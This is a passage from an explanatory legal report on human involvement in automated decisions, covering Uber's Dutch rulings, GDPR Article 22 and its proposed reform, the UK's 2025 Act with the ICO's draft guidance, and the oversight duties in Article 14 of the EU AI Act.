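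Uber claimed that people had investigated, but it lost this point mainly because it had so little evidence that their work influenced the result. According to WageIndicator, there were no examples or figures to show what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. If the Kraków team had cleared, say, 50 of 1,000 flagged drivers, that would have been good evidence that the team could change the outcome. It wouldn't have proved that the team reviewed cases well, but the court was deciding whether human involvement was real, an easier standard to meet.

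The burden of proof made a great difference. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so gaps in Uber's evidence counted against it. The patients suing Cigna are in a worse position because they have to reconstruct what its doctors did from millions of pages that the company holds. It makes sense to put the burden on the company, because only the company can record what its reviewers looked at and changed.

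The law firm BDK Advokati reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the drivers, but that the evidence was insufficient for a fourth. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, says Uber had to disclose the factors it used and, at an aggregate level, their weights.

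In October 2023 a district court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the case of two drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The court imposed the penalty because Uber had withheld the explanation, not because the review was symbolic.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice considered explanations of automated decisions again in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to produce that rating from her personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description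 of every step would be enough. The company might instead tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right to know. National law can't rule out disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret. SCHUFA gave OQ only her score and a broad outline, which would probably fail this test.

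A good explanation can also show that a reviewer did nothing. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if her existing debts had been €2,000 lower. If the same change would have reversed every similar refusal, whichever officer signed it, the officers contributed nothing. But the GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for automated decisions, so a lender that claims its officers decide can withhold the information that might disprove that claim. The applicant first needs other evidence, or a regulator willing to inspect the lender's records.

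Regulators have begun to punish companies for explaining automated decisions poorly. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained, when customers asked, why its algorithms had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit records. A regulator can prove this breach from the company's letters to its customers, but to show that a human review was only symbolic, it would have to find out how the reviewers worked.

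### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package was promoted as a way to save €5 billion by 2029.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, includes the Commission's wording. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace that right with a statement that organisations may take such decisions "only where" one of the existing exceptions applies. It would also widen the contract exception, so that a company could use it even if a person could have made the decision.

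The first change would probably have less effect than it seems, because the Court already treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. The second matters more, because regulators have tended to interpret "necessary" strictly. A lender that could hire 42 loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs to decide by software alone. Under the proposal, being able to hire them would no longer count against it. Customers would keep the right to human intervention after the decision.

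The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty. In some ways, a better argument is that the change would give companies less reason to pretend that a person makes the decision. Suppose the lender openly automates its decisions and refuses 1,200 of its 2,000 daily applicants. If 5 per cent of those refused ask for a human, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, the lender would receive 60 requests a day. Its three officers, who had 43 seconds for each application, would have 24 minutes for each request.

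That may well be a better use of their time, but the other 1,140 refused applicants would get no human review, and their cases aren't necessarily weak. Some won't know they can ask for a review, and others won't think it worth the trouble. The reform would be much easier to defend if lenders also had to check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards" against harmful automated decisions and opposes weakening it. The privacy group noyb objects more broadly in *AI* (2026) that the Commission chose a fast-track process for the Digital Omnibus package without assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

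Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, have moved back towards the existing text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the February draft had dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), the next version to deal with the article in detail, expressly restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But recital 38, in its explanatory introduction, appears to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. If so, the contract exception would still grow even though the right was formally restored.

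A recital can guide a court's interpretation but doesn't bind it as an article does, so this compromise might bring less certainty than either the Commission or its critics wanted. Barczentewicz (*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the Council's work on the whole package. He supports reform, and argues that the Council is cutting the binding text and expanding the recitals, which gives more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, also thinks the Council has gone in the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

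Neither the Commission's wording nor the May draft defines human involvement. A company would still avoid Article 22 by showing that a person took a real part in the decision, and courts would still have to decide what counts as a real part. A wider contract exception would only reduce the incentive to claim human involvement falsely.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White summarises the main changes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* but doesn't mention Article 22, so the Council's agreed text may differ from the May wording. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects around February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The current Article 22 still applies across the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced it.

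## The United Kingdom's definition of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22 and its undefined word "solely". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published more detailed draft guidance on 31 March 2026.

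### From a ban to a set of safeguards

The rules still cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can now automate such a decision on almost any of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests, rather than having to fit one of the old exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation or explicit consent. As safeguards, it must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

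Stricter rules remain for sensitive data. An organisation that uses such data even partly in a solely automated decision needs the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This could apply to employers who think they are only ranking CVs. If an applicant attributes a career gap to illness and the software takes that into account, the employer has probably used health data.

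The Act also lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that a given kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore count approving refusals in batches as meaningful involvement without passing a new act.

The police and the intelligence services have their own versions of these rules. The police can withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* calls this a significant departure from EU law, because the review comes after the decision has taken effect. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision is therefore not entirely automated if an analyst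 could have intervened, even if the analyst never does. An ordinary employer can't rely on an unused opportunity, because Article 22A requires actual involvement.

### The ICO's tests

The central chapter of the draft guidance is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM). It first explains when a system makes a decision. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card does not make one, because it only applies a rule that a person chose. A lettings platform that blocks a lease after analysing someone's rental history and behaviour does make a decision, because it evaluates the person.

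If the decision is also significant, the organisation has to show that a person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO has several criteria for judging this.

The person must act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the system doesn't count, because that happens before anyone applies, and neither does entering the data. The person should meet the criteria for every decision, so the ICO rejects occasional spot checks. If a manager checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. Someone on the loop could perhaps meet the criteria by examining every case and stopping the bad ones, but not by watching the overall flow.

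The person needs the discretion and authority to alter the decision. In 2019 the ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they wouldn't be penalised for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report (2019). The draft's list of criteria omits this but probably should include it, since a reviewer with full formal power to disagree may still fear being penalised for doing so.

The person involved should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. The ICO advises particular care with profiling, because reviewers often can't fully explain or challenge a complex profile.

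**Competence.** The reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the reviewer's capacity gets more emphasis here than in the earlier guidance. However, the experiment in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI showed that training may not be enough.

The ICO sets no minimum review time. A reviewer who takes 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, plainly can't consider the relevant data.

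The table applies these criteria to three examples from the ICO's draft guidance and two from *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the recruitment report the ICO published on the same day.

| Example | What the person does | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for lateness | An HR manager reviews the clocking-in data and decides to issue the warning | Yes |
| Factory pay | Nobody reviews the rate that software sets for each shift | No |
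| Credit limit | Staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result | No |
| Candidates marked red, amber or green | A manager glances at the red ones before rejecting them | No, for the red candidates |
| Ranked candidates | A recruiter weighs every score and set of answers, with access to CVs, and decides on each person | Yes |

Most of these examples are easy to judge because the ICO tells the reader what the person did. In practice, the two sides usually disagree about that. The HR manager's involvement counts as meaningful because she reviewed the data, but an employer's file might look much the same if she had signed forty warnings without reading them. She could also have read the data carefully without asking whether a delayed train had made the employee late.

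The ICO says organisations "should" keep a record of how a person was involved, but uses "must" for the timing of the involvement. A log of clicks would be a limited record because it wouldn't show whether anyone had thought about the case.

### Involvement before, intervention after

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. Only involvement takes a decision outside the special rules, so the bank in the credit limit example can't avoid those rules by offering to review its decisions when customers complain.

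According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a reviewer who intervenes should have access to all the relevant data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must act on a request within one month, or within three if the request is complex. It must also explain the particular decision, which a general privacy notice doesn't do. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found.

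The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often these reviews change the result. If reviewers keep reversing the system's decisions, something is probably wrong with the system.

### No final guidance yet

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the final version was due that summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. There is therefore no final version yet, and the tests above may change.

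The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations in force since 12 May 2026. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. To prepare it, the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The themes of the call for evidence include logging and who is legally responsible for an agent's use of personal data.

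AI agents will make the timing test harder to apply. An agent that handles a job application may search for the applicant online, discard some results, write a summary and propose a score. A manager who reads the summary is involved before the rejection, but the agent has already chosen what the manager will see.

### What employers called human review

The ICO's recruitment study shows how organisations apply the idea of human involvement in practice. During 2025 the regulator contacted 37 employers it thought were likely to be using automated recruitment tools. It held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with the other 21, according to the report's *Introduction*. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also read privacy notices and risk assessments.

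Most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. Typically, software gave each candidate a "fit" score based on written answers, a personality test or a game. A hiring manager saw the scores on a dashboard and picked people for the next stage by hand, which the employers regarded as human review.

The ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. They considered the candidates near the top, but rubber-stamped the rejection of those near the bottom or didn't intervene at all. In the same round for the same job, a successful candidate could therefore get a real human decision, as the employers described, while an unsuccessful one got an automated decision.

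The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers were probably making solely automated decisions. These 16 had not put the required safeguards in place because they didn't think the rules applied to them, although many employers in the study had ordinary procedures that let candidates contest a rejection. All 16 agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations.

The 16 employers make up 43 per cent of the group, but that share can't be generalised to all British employers, because the ICO chose employers that seemed likely to use these tools and taking part was voluntary. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than those who don't. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the work as neither an audit nor an investigation. The ICO didn't study outcomes, so its findings don't show how many good candidates the software rejected.

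### Inconsistent oversight and the cost of compliance

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In that survey, 84 per cent said they check automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they check outputs.

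In another government survey, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. Among large businesses, the figure was 10 per cent. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and it infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement. Its own recruitment study gives good reason to doubt this inference, because an employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions will report that it does not automate them.

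Figures from finance show that surveys don't always use the legal definition. In 2024, 55 per cent of financial firms' AI applications reportedly involved automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those automated uses were fully autonomous. Under the ICO's definition, all the automated uses should lack meaningful human involvement.

The assessment estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organisation £111, assuming one manager, costing £35 an hour, reads about 14,000 words once at 75 words a minute. The ICO calls this a lower bound and expects large organisations to pay more because several teams will need to read it. It also cites a government estimate that the 2025 Act will save businesses £4.7 million a year in legal advice about AI. The assessment attributes most of the cost of changing internal processes to the Act rather than the guidance, and gives no estimate of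 the cost of reviewing decisions properly. For a busy recruiter, reviewing the applications would cost much more than reading the guidance.

### Who rejected the other 1,950?

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a graduate scheme. Software scores and ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50, invites 10 people to interview and clicks a button that rejects everyone else. The recruiter decided about the 50 people whose applications she read, including the 40 she turned down. It's less clear whether she or the software decided about the other 1,950.

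The employer's best argument is that the recruiter did, because she chose to consider only 50 people and could have opened any other application. She has authority, and she pressed the button before anyone received a rejection. But she never assessed the other applications or took their contents into account. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* discusses an almost identical case, in which managers interview the highest-scoring candidates and a manager who hasn't considered every application rejects the rest by hand. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated.

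A person set the rule "interview the top 50", but the software's evaluation determines who is rejected, because the rule can't identify the 51st applicant until the software has evaluated all 2,000. The employer therefore can't equate it with a shop's rule about payment cards just because a person set both. The software's maker isn't legally responsible for the decision just because it designed the score. Arnold & Porter points out that an organisation that buys an AI tool remains responsible for the decisions it makes with it. So the employer made 1,950 automated decisions, even though nobody who works there formed a view about any of the rejected applicants.

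The employer could handle the 1,950 in several ways. The times in the table are illustrative.

| What the recruiter does | Recruiter's time | Who decides about the 1,950? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all with one click | Seconds | Software |
| Glances at each score for 10 seconds | 5 hours 25 minutes | Software, judging by the ICO's red, amber and green example |
| Reads a random 100 for 5 minutes each | 8 hours 20 minutes | The recruiter for 100, software for 1,850 |
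| Reads all of them for 5 minutes each | 162 hours 30 minutes | The recruiter, if she is trained and free to disagree |
| Lets software reject them openly and spends 15 minutes on each of the 5 per cent who ask for a review | About 24 hours | Software first, then a person for those who ask |

Reading every application would take about four working weeks and cost nearly £5,700 at the ICO's rate of £35 an hour. Reviewing only the challenges would cost about £850, plus the cost of explaining 1,950 decisions, though software could draft much of the explanations. So many employers will probably choose to admit that they automate.

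An easier way for employers to reduce the number of automated decisions is to use yes-or-no screening questions about essential requirements. The ICO doesn't treat these as automated decisions, because the software only applies a rule that a person has already set. This makes sense for the right to work in the UK or a nurse's registration. But an employer could also ask whether applicants have five years' experience and reject someone with four years and eleven months. That applicant wouldn't get the safeguards that someone with a low fit score gets, although a recruiter who read her application might well have interviewed her. It is unclear how far employers can go in turning matters of judgement into screening questions.

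### Does the reform weaken protection?

The law has changed substantially for the 1,950 applicants. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, a draft written under the previous law, discusses a company that eliminates half its candidates on test scores without a person considering their overall performance. It calls this "unlawful" unless an exception applies. Exceptions were hard to find. The ICO's *Key findings* say consent and contract are unlikely to be suitable grounds in most recruitment. An employer can now lawfully reject the same people if it provides the safeguards and does not use sensitive data.

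The main criticism is that the new law leaves applicants to protect themselves. Under the old law, the employer had to justify automating the decision before it rejected anyone. Now a rejected applicant has to suspect a mistake and ask for a review, and many won't. Even a successful challenge may come too late, because the employer has a month to respond and may have filled the post by then. The ICO's older draft required employers to correct errors quickly enough to avoid unfairly eliminating candidates, and the final guidance would be stronger if it kept that requirement.

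Applicants who get an unsatisfactory answer depend on the regulator, the ICO. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported in June 2026 that the ICO faced a threat of legal action over claims that it had ignored thousands of data protection complaints. Critics called its new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin". If the critics are right, applicants will have little protection against an employer that ignores the safeguards.

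Defenders of the reform can reply that the old ban protected applicants much less than it appeared to, because it gave employers the same incentive to falsely claim human involvement that Article 22 still gives them in the EU. The law firm Reed Smith says many organisations that claimed to include human review did so in an "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied" way. Their applicants had neither a human decision nor the safeguards meant to replace it. The reform makes it much easier for such employers to admit that their decisions are automated, which would give their applicants an explanation and a right to a review.

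This is a good argument, but the reform reduces the incentive to pretend without removing it. An employer that falsely says the recruiter considered everyone still saves about 24 hours of reviews and, as in the EU, avoids explaining 1,950 rejections, so its applicants are unlikely to discover the truth. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but it will deter few employers if they don't expect anyone to check.

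The recruitment study suggests checking is feasible. The ICO found 16 probable cases by writing to 37 employers to ask how their tools worked, which no rejected applicant could have done. Regular inquiries like this would probably discourage false claims of human review more than waiting for complaints would.

Human involvement isn't always the better protection for applicants. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each of 1,950 applications after seeing the scores may adopt the software's bias, as the recruiters and lenders in the European experiment did. Because a person was involved, the applicants would also lose the right to an explanation that might have exposed the bias. Italy's draft employment rule would avoid this problem for existing workers by letting them ask how far AI influenced a decision, even if a manager made it. If British applicants had the same right, employers would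 gain much less by claiming that a person had decided.

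## The EU AI Act: designing systems that people can oversee

The British test concerns what a person did with a particular decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, requiring companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include those meant for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

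### What the provider must build

The Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a benefits office treating a fraud warning as proof of fraud.

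The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that explains each warning, identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review, or do both. The provider therefore has some room to pass the work on to the deployer, and a financial reason to do so, because adding an instruction to the manual costs less than building a better screen.

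Whatever the mix, the people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

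None of this requires a person to approve each output. By Baum and Laux's test, someone on the loop could have all five abilities.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database to identify people. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it.

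Suppose a stadium lawfully scans 100,000 visitors, and the system wrongly matches 100 of them with people on a list of banned fans. If each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches, ten innocent people would face removal after one check, and one after two. The real gain will be smaller, because a resemblance that fools one checker will often fool the other. Under the requirement to check "separately", the second checker should at least not see the first one's answer. A second check also means that more true matches are missed. If each checker wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, two checkers will miss 19 per cent.

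The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This allows an exemption where a mistake may do the most harm, because a wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or deportation.

### The deployer's staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority for the job, and to make sure they have "the necessary support". The GDPR guidelines call for authority and competence, but support is an additional requirement, and even a well-qualified person lacks it if they have to review 400 cases a day.

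Beyond that, deployers can organise their staff as they like, but they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. So a claimant who learns after eight months why her payment stopped may find that the logs no longer exist, unless another law required the deployer to keep them longer.

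IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the time or skill to do it.

The training requirement in Article 26(2) has become more important because the EU weakened a broader one. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, they now only have to take measures to support its development (Recital 8).

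### A tool that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. Software scores each one for signs of fraud and sends the 300 highest-scoring claims to three investigators. The agency withholds payment on those claims until someone has checked them. Each investigator works 150 hours a month, which allows 90 minutes per claim. Of the 300 claims, 60 are fraudulent, so 240 honest households wait for their money.

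The table shows one way to give the investigators and their supervisor the five abilities.

| Ability | Interface | Staffing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Lists known weak points, such as claimants with irregular income | Someone who watches overall results as well as single claims | The outcome of every check, by type of claimant |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Shows the claim before the score | Enough time, and no target for the number of frauds found | The investigator's first view and final decision |
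| Interpret the output | Shows how many claims with similar scores proved fraudulent | Training in what the score means | The score and reasons that the investigator saw |
| Disregard or reverse | A simple way to release the payment | Power to do so without asking a manager | What the software proposed and what the investigator did |
| Stop | A control that returns claims to ordinary processing | A person on duty who may use it, and staff who can work without the software | Who stopped it, when and why |

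Monitoring the tool is difficult because it always picks 300 claims, so a fault doesn't change the number of warnings. Suppose the agency redesigns its form, and the software starts to read an empty rent box as a rent of zero. The list fills up with pensioners who own their homes, and the investigators find 24 frauds a month instead of 60. An investigator who handles only single claims would clear the pensioners one at a time and might take weeks to see the pattern.

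Investigators can misread a score even when the software works well. Only one in five of the selected claims is fraudulent, but a score of 90 out of 100 looks like a 90 per cent chance of fraud. An investigator who reads it that way will open most files expecting to find fraud.

Ninety minutes per claim won't necessarily prevent automation bias either. These investigators see only claims that the software suspects, so they may forget what an ordinary claim looks like. The agency could add 30 random claims to the queue each month without marking them. If the investigators reported irregularities in the random claims about as often as in the suspected ones, they would probably be reacting to a claim's presence in the queue. The random claims would also help the agency estimate how much fraud the software misses. It would be fair to keep paying those 30 households while their claims are investigated.

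The power not to use the system "in any particular situation" covers more than single cases. After a flood, hundreds of households may change address in a week, and the software may treat frequent moves as suspicious. A supervisor should be able to stop using the system for the whole district for a while.

The stop control depends on what counts as a safe state. For a factory robot, that usually means standing still. If stopping the fraud software also froze every pending claim, 10,000 households would go unpaid, so here the safe state is for the agency to keep paying and use another method to choose which claims to check. This works only if the agency has kept some staff who know how to use that method.

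### Automation bias as a legal term

The second of the five abilities is awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. The Act's history barely explains why the legislators chose only this bias. The European Parliament had referred to experiments and recommended training and safer design, but the final recitals omit that explanation.

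The Act requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people who are aware of it may still not resist it. The provider could argue that it complies by displaying the words "You may rely too much on this system". Training didn't protect the doctors in the Pakistan trial from flawed advice. Conversely, a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

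Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures to make automation bias less likely. This fits the article's purpose better than only requiring a warning. But a provider facing a fine could reply that the legislators wrote "aware" when they could have written "reduce". The maximum fine for a company is generally €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a court may hesitate to interpret "aware" so broadly.

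A provider worried about liability could also overcorrect by designing its system to express doubt about everything, which would lead people to override it too often. The deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of those mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this, preferring human errors to a gradual transfer of power to machines. They also ask whether automation bias and algorithm aversion might cancel each other out. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives reason to doubt this, since distrust of the advice didn't stop its discrimination from affecting people's choices.

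#### Who is responsible for the bias?

Automation bias can stem from the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, but the deployer controls other causes, including workload, training, the working environment and what happens to staff who make mistakes. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes.

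Suppose the benefits agency doubles the number of selected claims to 600 without hiring anyone, so that investigators now have 45 minutes for each claim. The software is the same, and its provider could hardly have prevented this. If a court rejected Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the agency would have no specific duty about automation bias, though a claimant's lawyer could still argue that the investigators lacked "the necessary support".

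#### Why a breach is hard to prove

Awareness is a state of mind that is hard to infer from a single mistake. An investigator who wrongly confirms a warning may have deferred to the software, been tired, or misjudged a difficult claim. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Recreating the work as an experiment would be expensive, and no standard test for automation bias exists. Psychologists still dispute how much a well-known test for unconscious social bias can predict. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including what the staff knew about automation bias and how quickly they made their decisions.

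The expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a provider says that its hiring software should select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The software invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. But the employer's overseer may look at the candidates and judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's figure. If people disagree about the right answer, it's difficult to show that she was biased when she accepted the software's answer.

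Benefit fraud is easier in this respect, because an investigation can often establish what happened. But the agency won't know which of the 9,700 claims that nobody investigated were fraudulent.

### Does human review change the classification?

All these duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, this depends only on whether the system's intended purpose is on the Act's list, and human involvement "has no effect" on that. Under this reading, a provider cannot avoid the duties by stating in the manual that an official always makes the final decision. By contrast, a company can escape Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a person.

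Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. The Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly, and none applies to a system that profiles people.

In the draft, a preparatory task takes place before the assessment and has very little effect on it. A tool that finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines for an official can qualify, but one that recommends a result or evaluates the particular case can't. Similarly, under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, software may sort documents into fixed folders but not score them or mark some as "less useful".

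The draft includes several examples from public benefits.

| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Flags claims for a human fraud investigator | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age | Exempt |
| Translates claims | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, as the official must review the relevant information in the reports |

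The fraud tool in the earlier example is clearly high-risk under this approach. It evaluates each claim and probably profiles the claimants too. The Commission includes such tools because a warning can lead to more scrutiny, delay or suspension even if a person makes every later decision. A bank's fraud detector may be treated more leniently, because the credit-scoring category has an express exception for detecting financial fraud and the benefits category does not.

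The exemption for medical summaries is much harder to defend. A summary that leaves out a failed treatment could make a patient lose her benefit as easily as a bad recommendation could. The Commission relies on the official to review the reports. But Article 14 doesn't apply to an exempt tool, so the provider has no duty under that article to make the summary easy to check or to address automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier pointed out this gap in 2025. They propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before declaring a system exempt, which seems a modest requirement given the other duties they would avoid.

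Under the draft, the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory. Although human review can't remove a system from the list, it can help the system qualify for an exemption. Providers will probably test how much human review can help, but customers may restrain them. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that customers won't buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification.

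The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) still expects regulators to use them as a benchmark. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted them by early December. The general principles part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) announces separate guidelines on the duties themselves. Advice on what effective oversight requires is more likely to appear there.

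### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes on the Act's list, such as benefits and hiring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

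According to the regulation's recitals, the delay resulted from late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's classification guidelines, due in February 2026, were also late, and that this helped the postponement pass more quickly. More than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

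A benefits agency that already uses a fraud tool may have until 2 August 2030, the final deadline in Article 111(2) of the AI Act for high-risk systems meant for public authorities.

There is therefore no direct evidence on whether Article 14 works. No regulator has been able to enforce it against a high-risk system, and nobody can compare systems built under a binding Article 14 with those built without it. Evidence about human oversight still comes from experiments and other laws. If deployers need a year of use to produce meaningful figures, the first results will arrive around the end of 2028.

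An agency could use the delay to record during 2027 how often its investigators wrongly confirm or dismiss a warning, then change its screens and staffing and measure again. Without the earlier figures, it will be hard to tell whether the changes helped. Few agencies are likely to do this voluntarily, since the results might embarrass them.

### How to test whether oversight works

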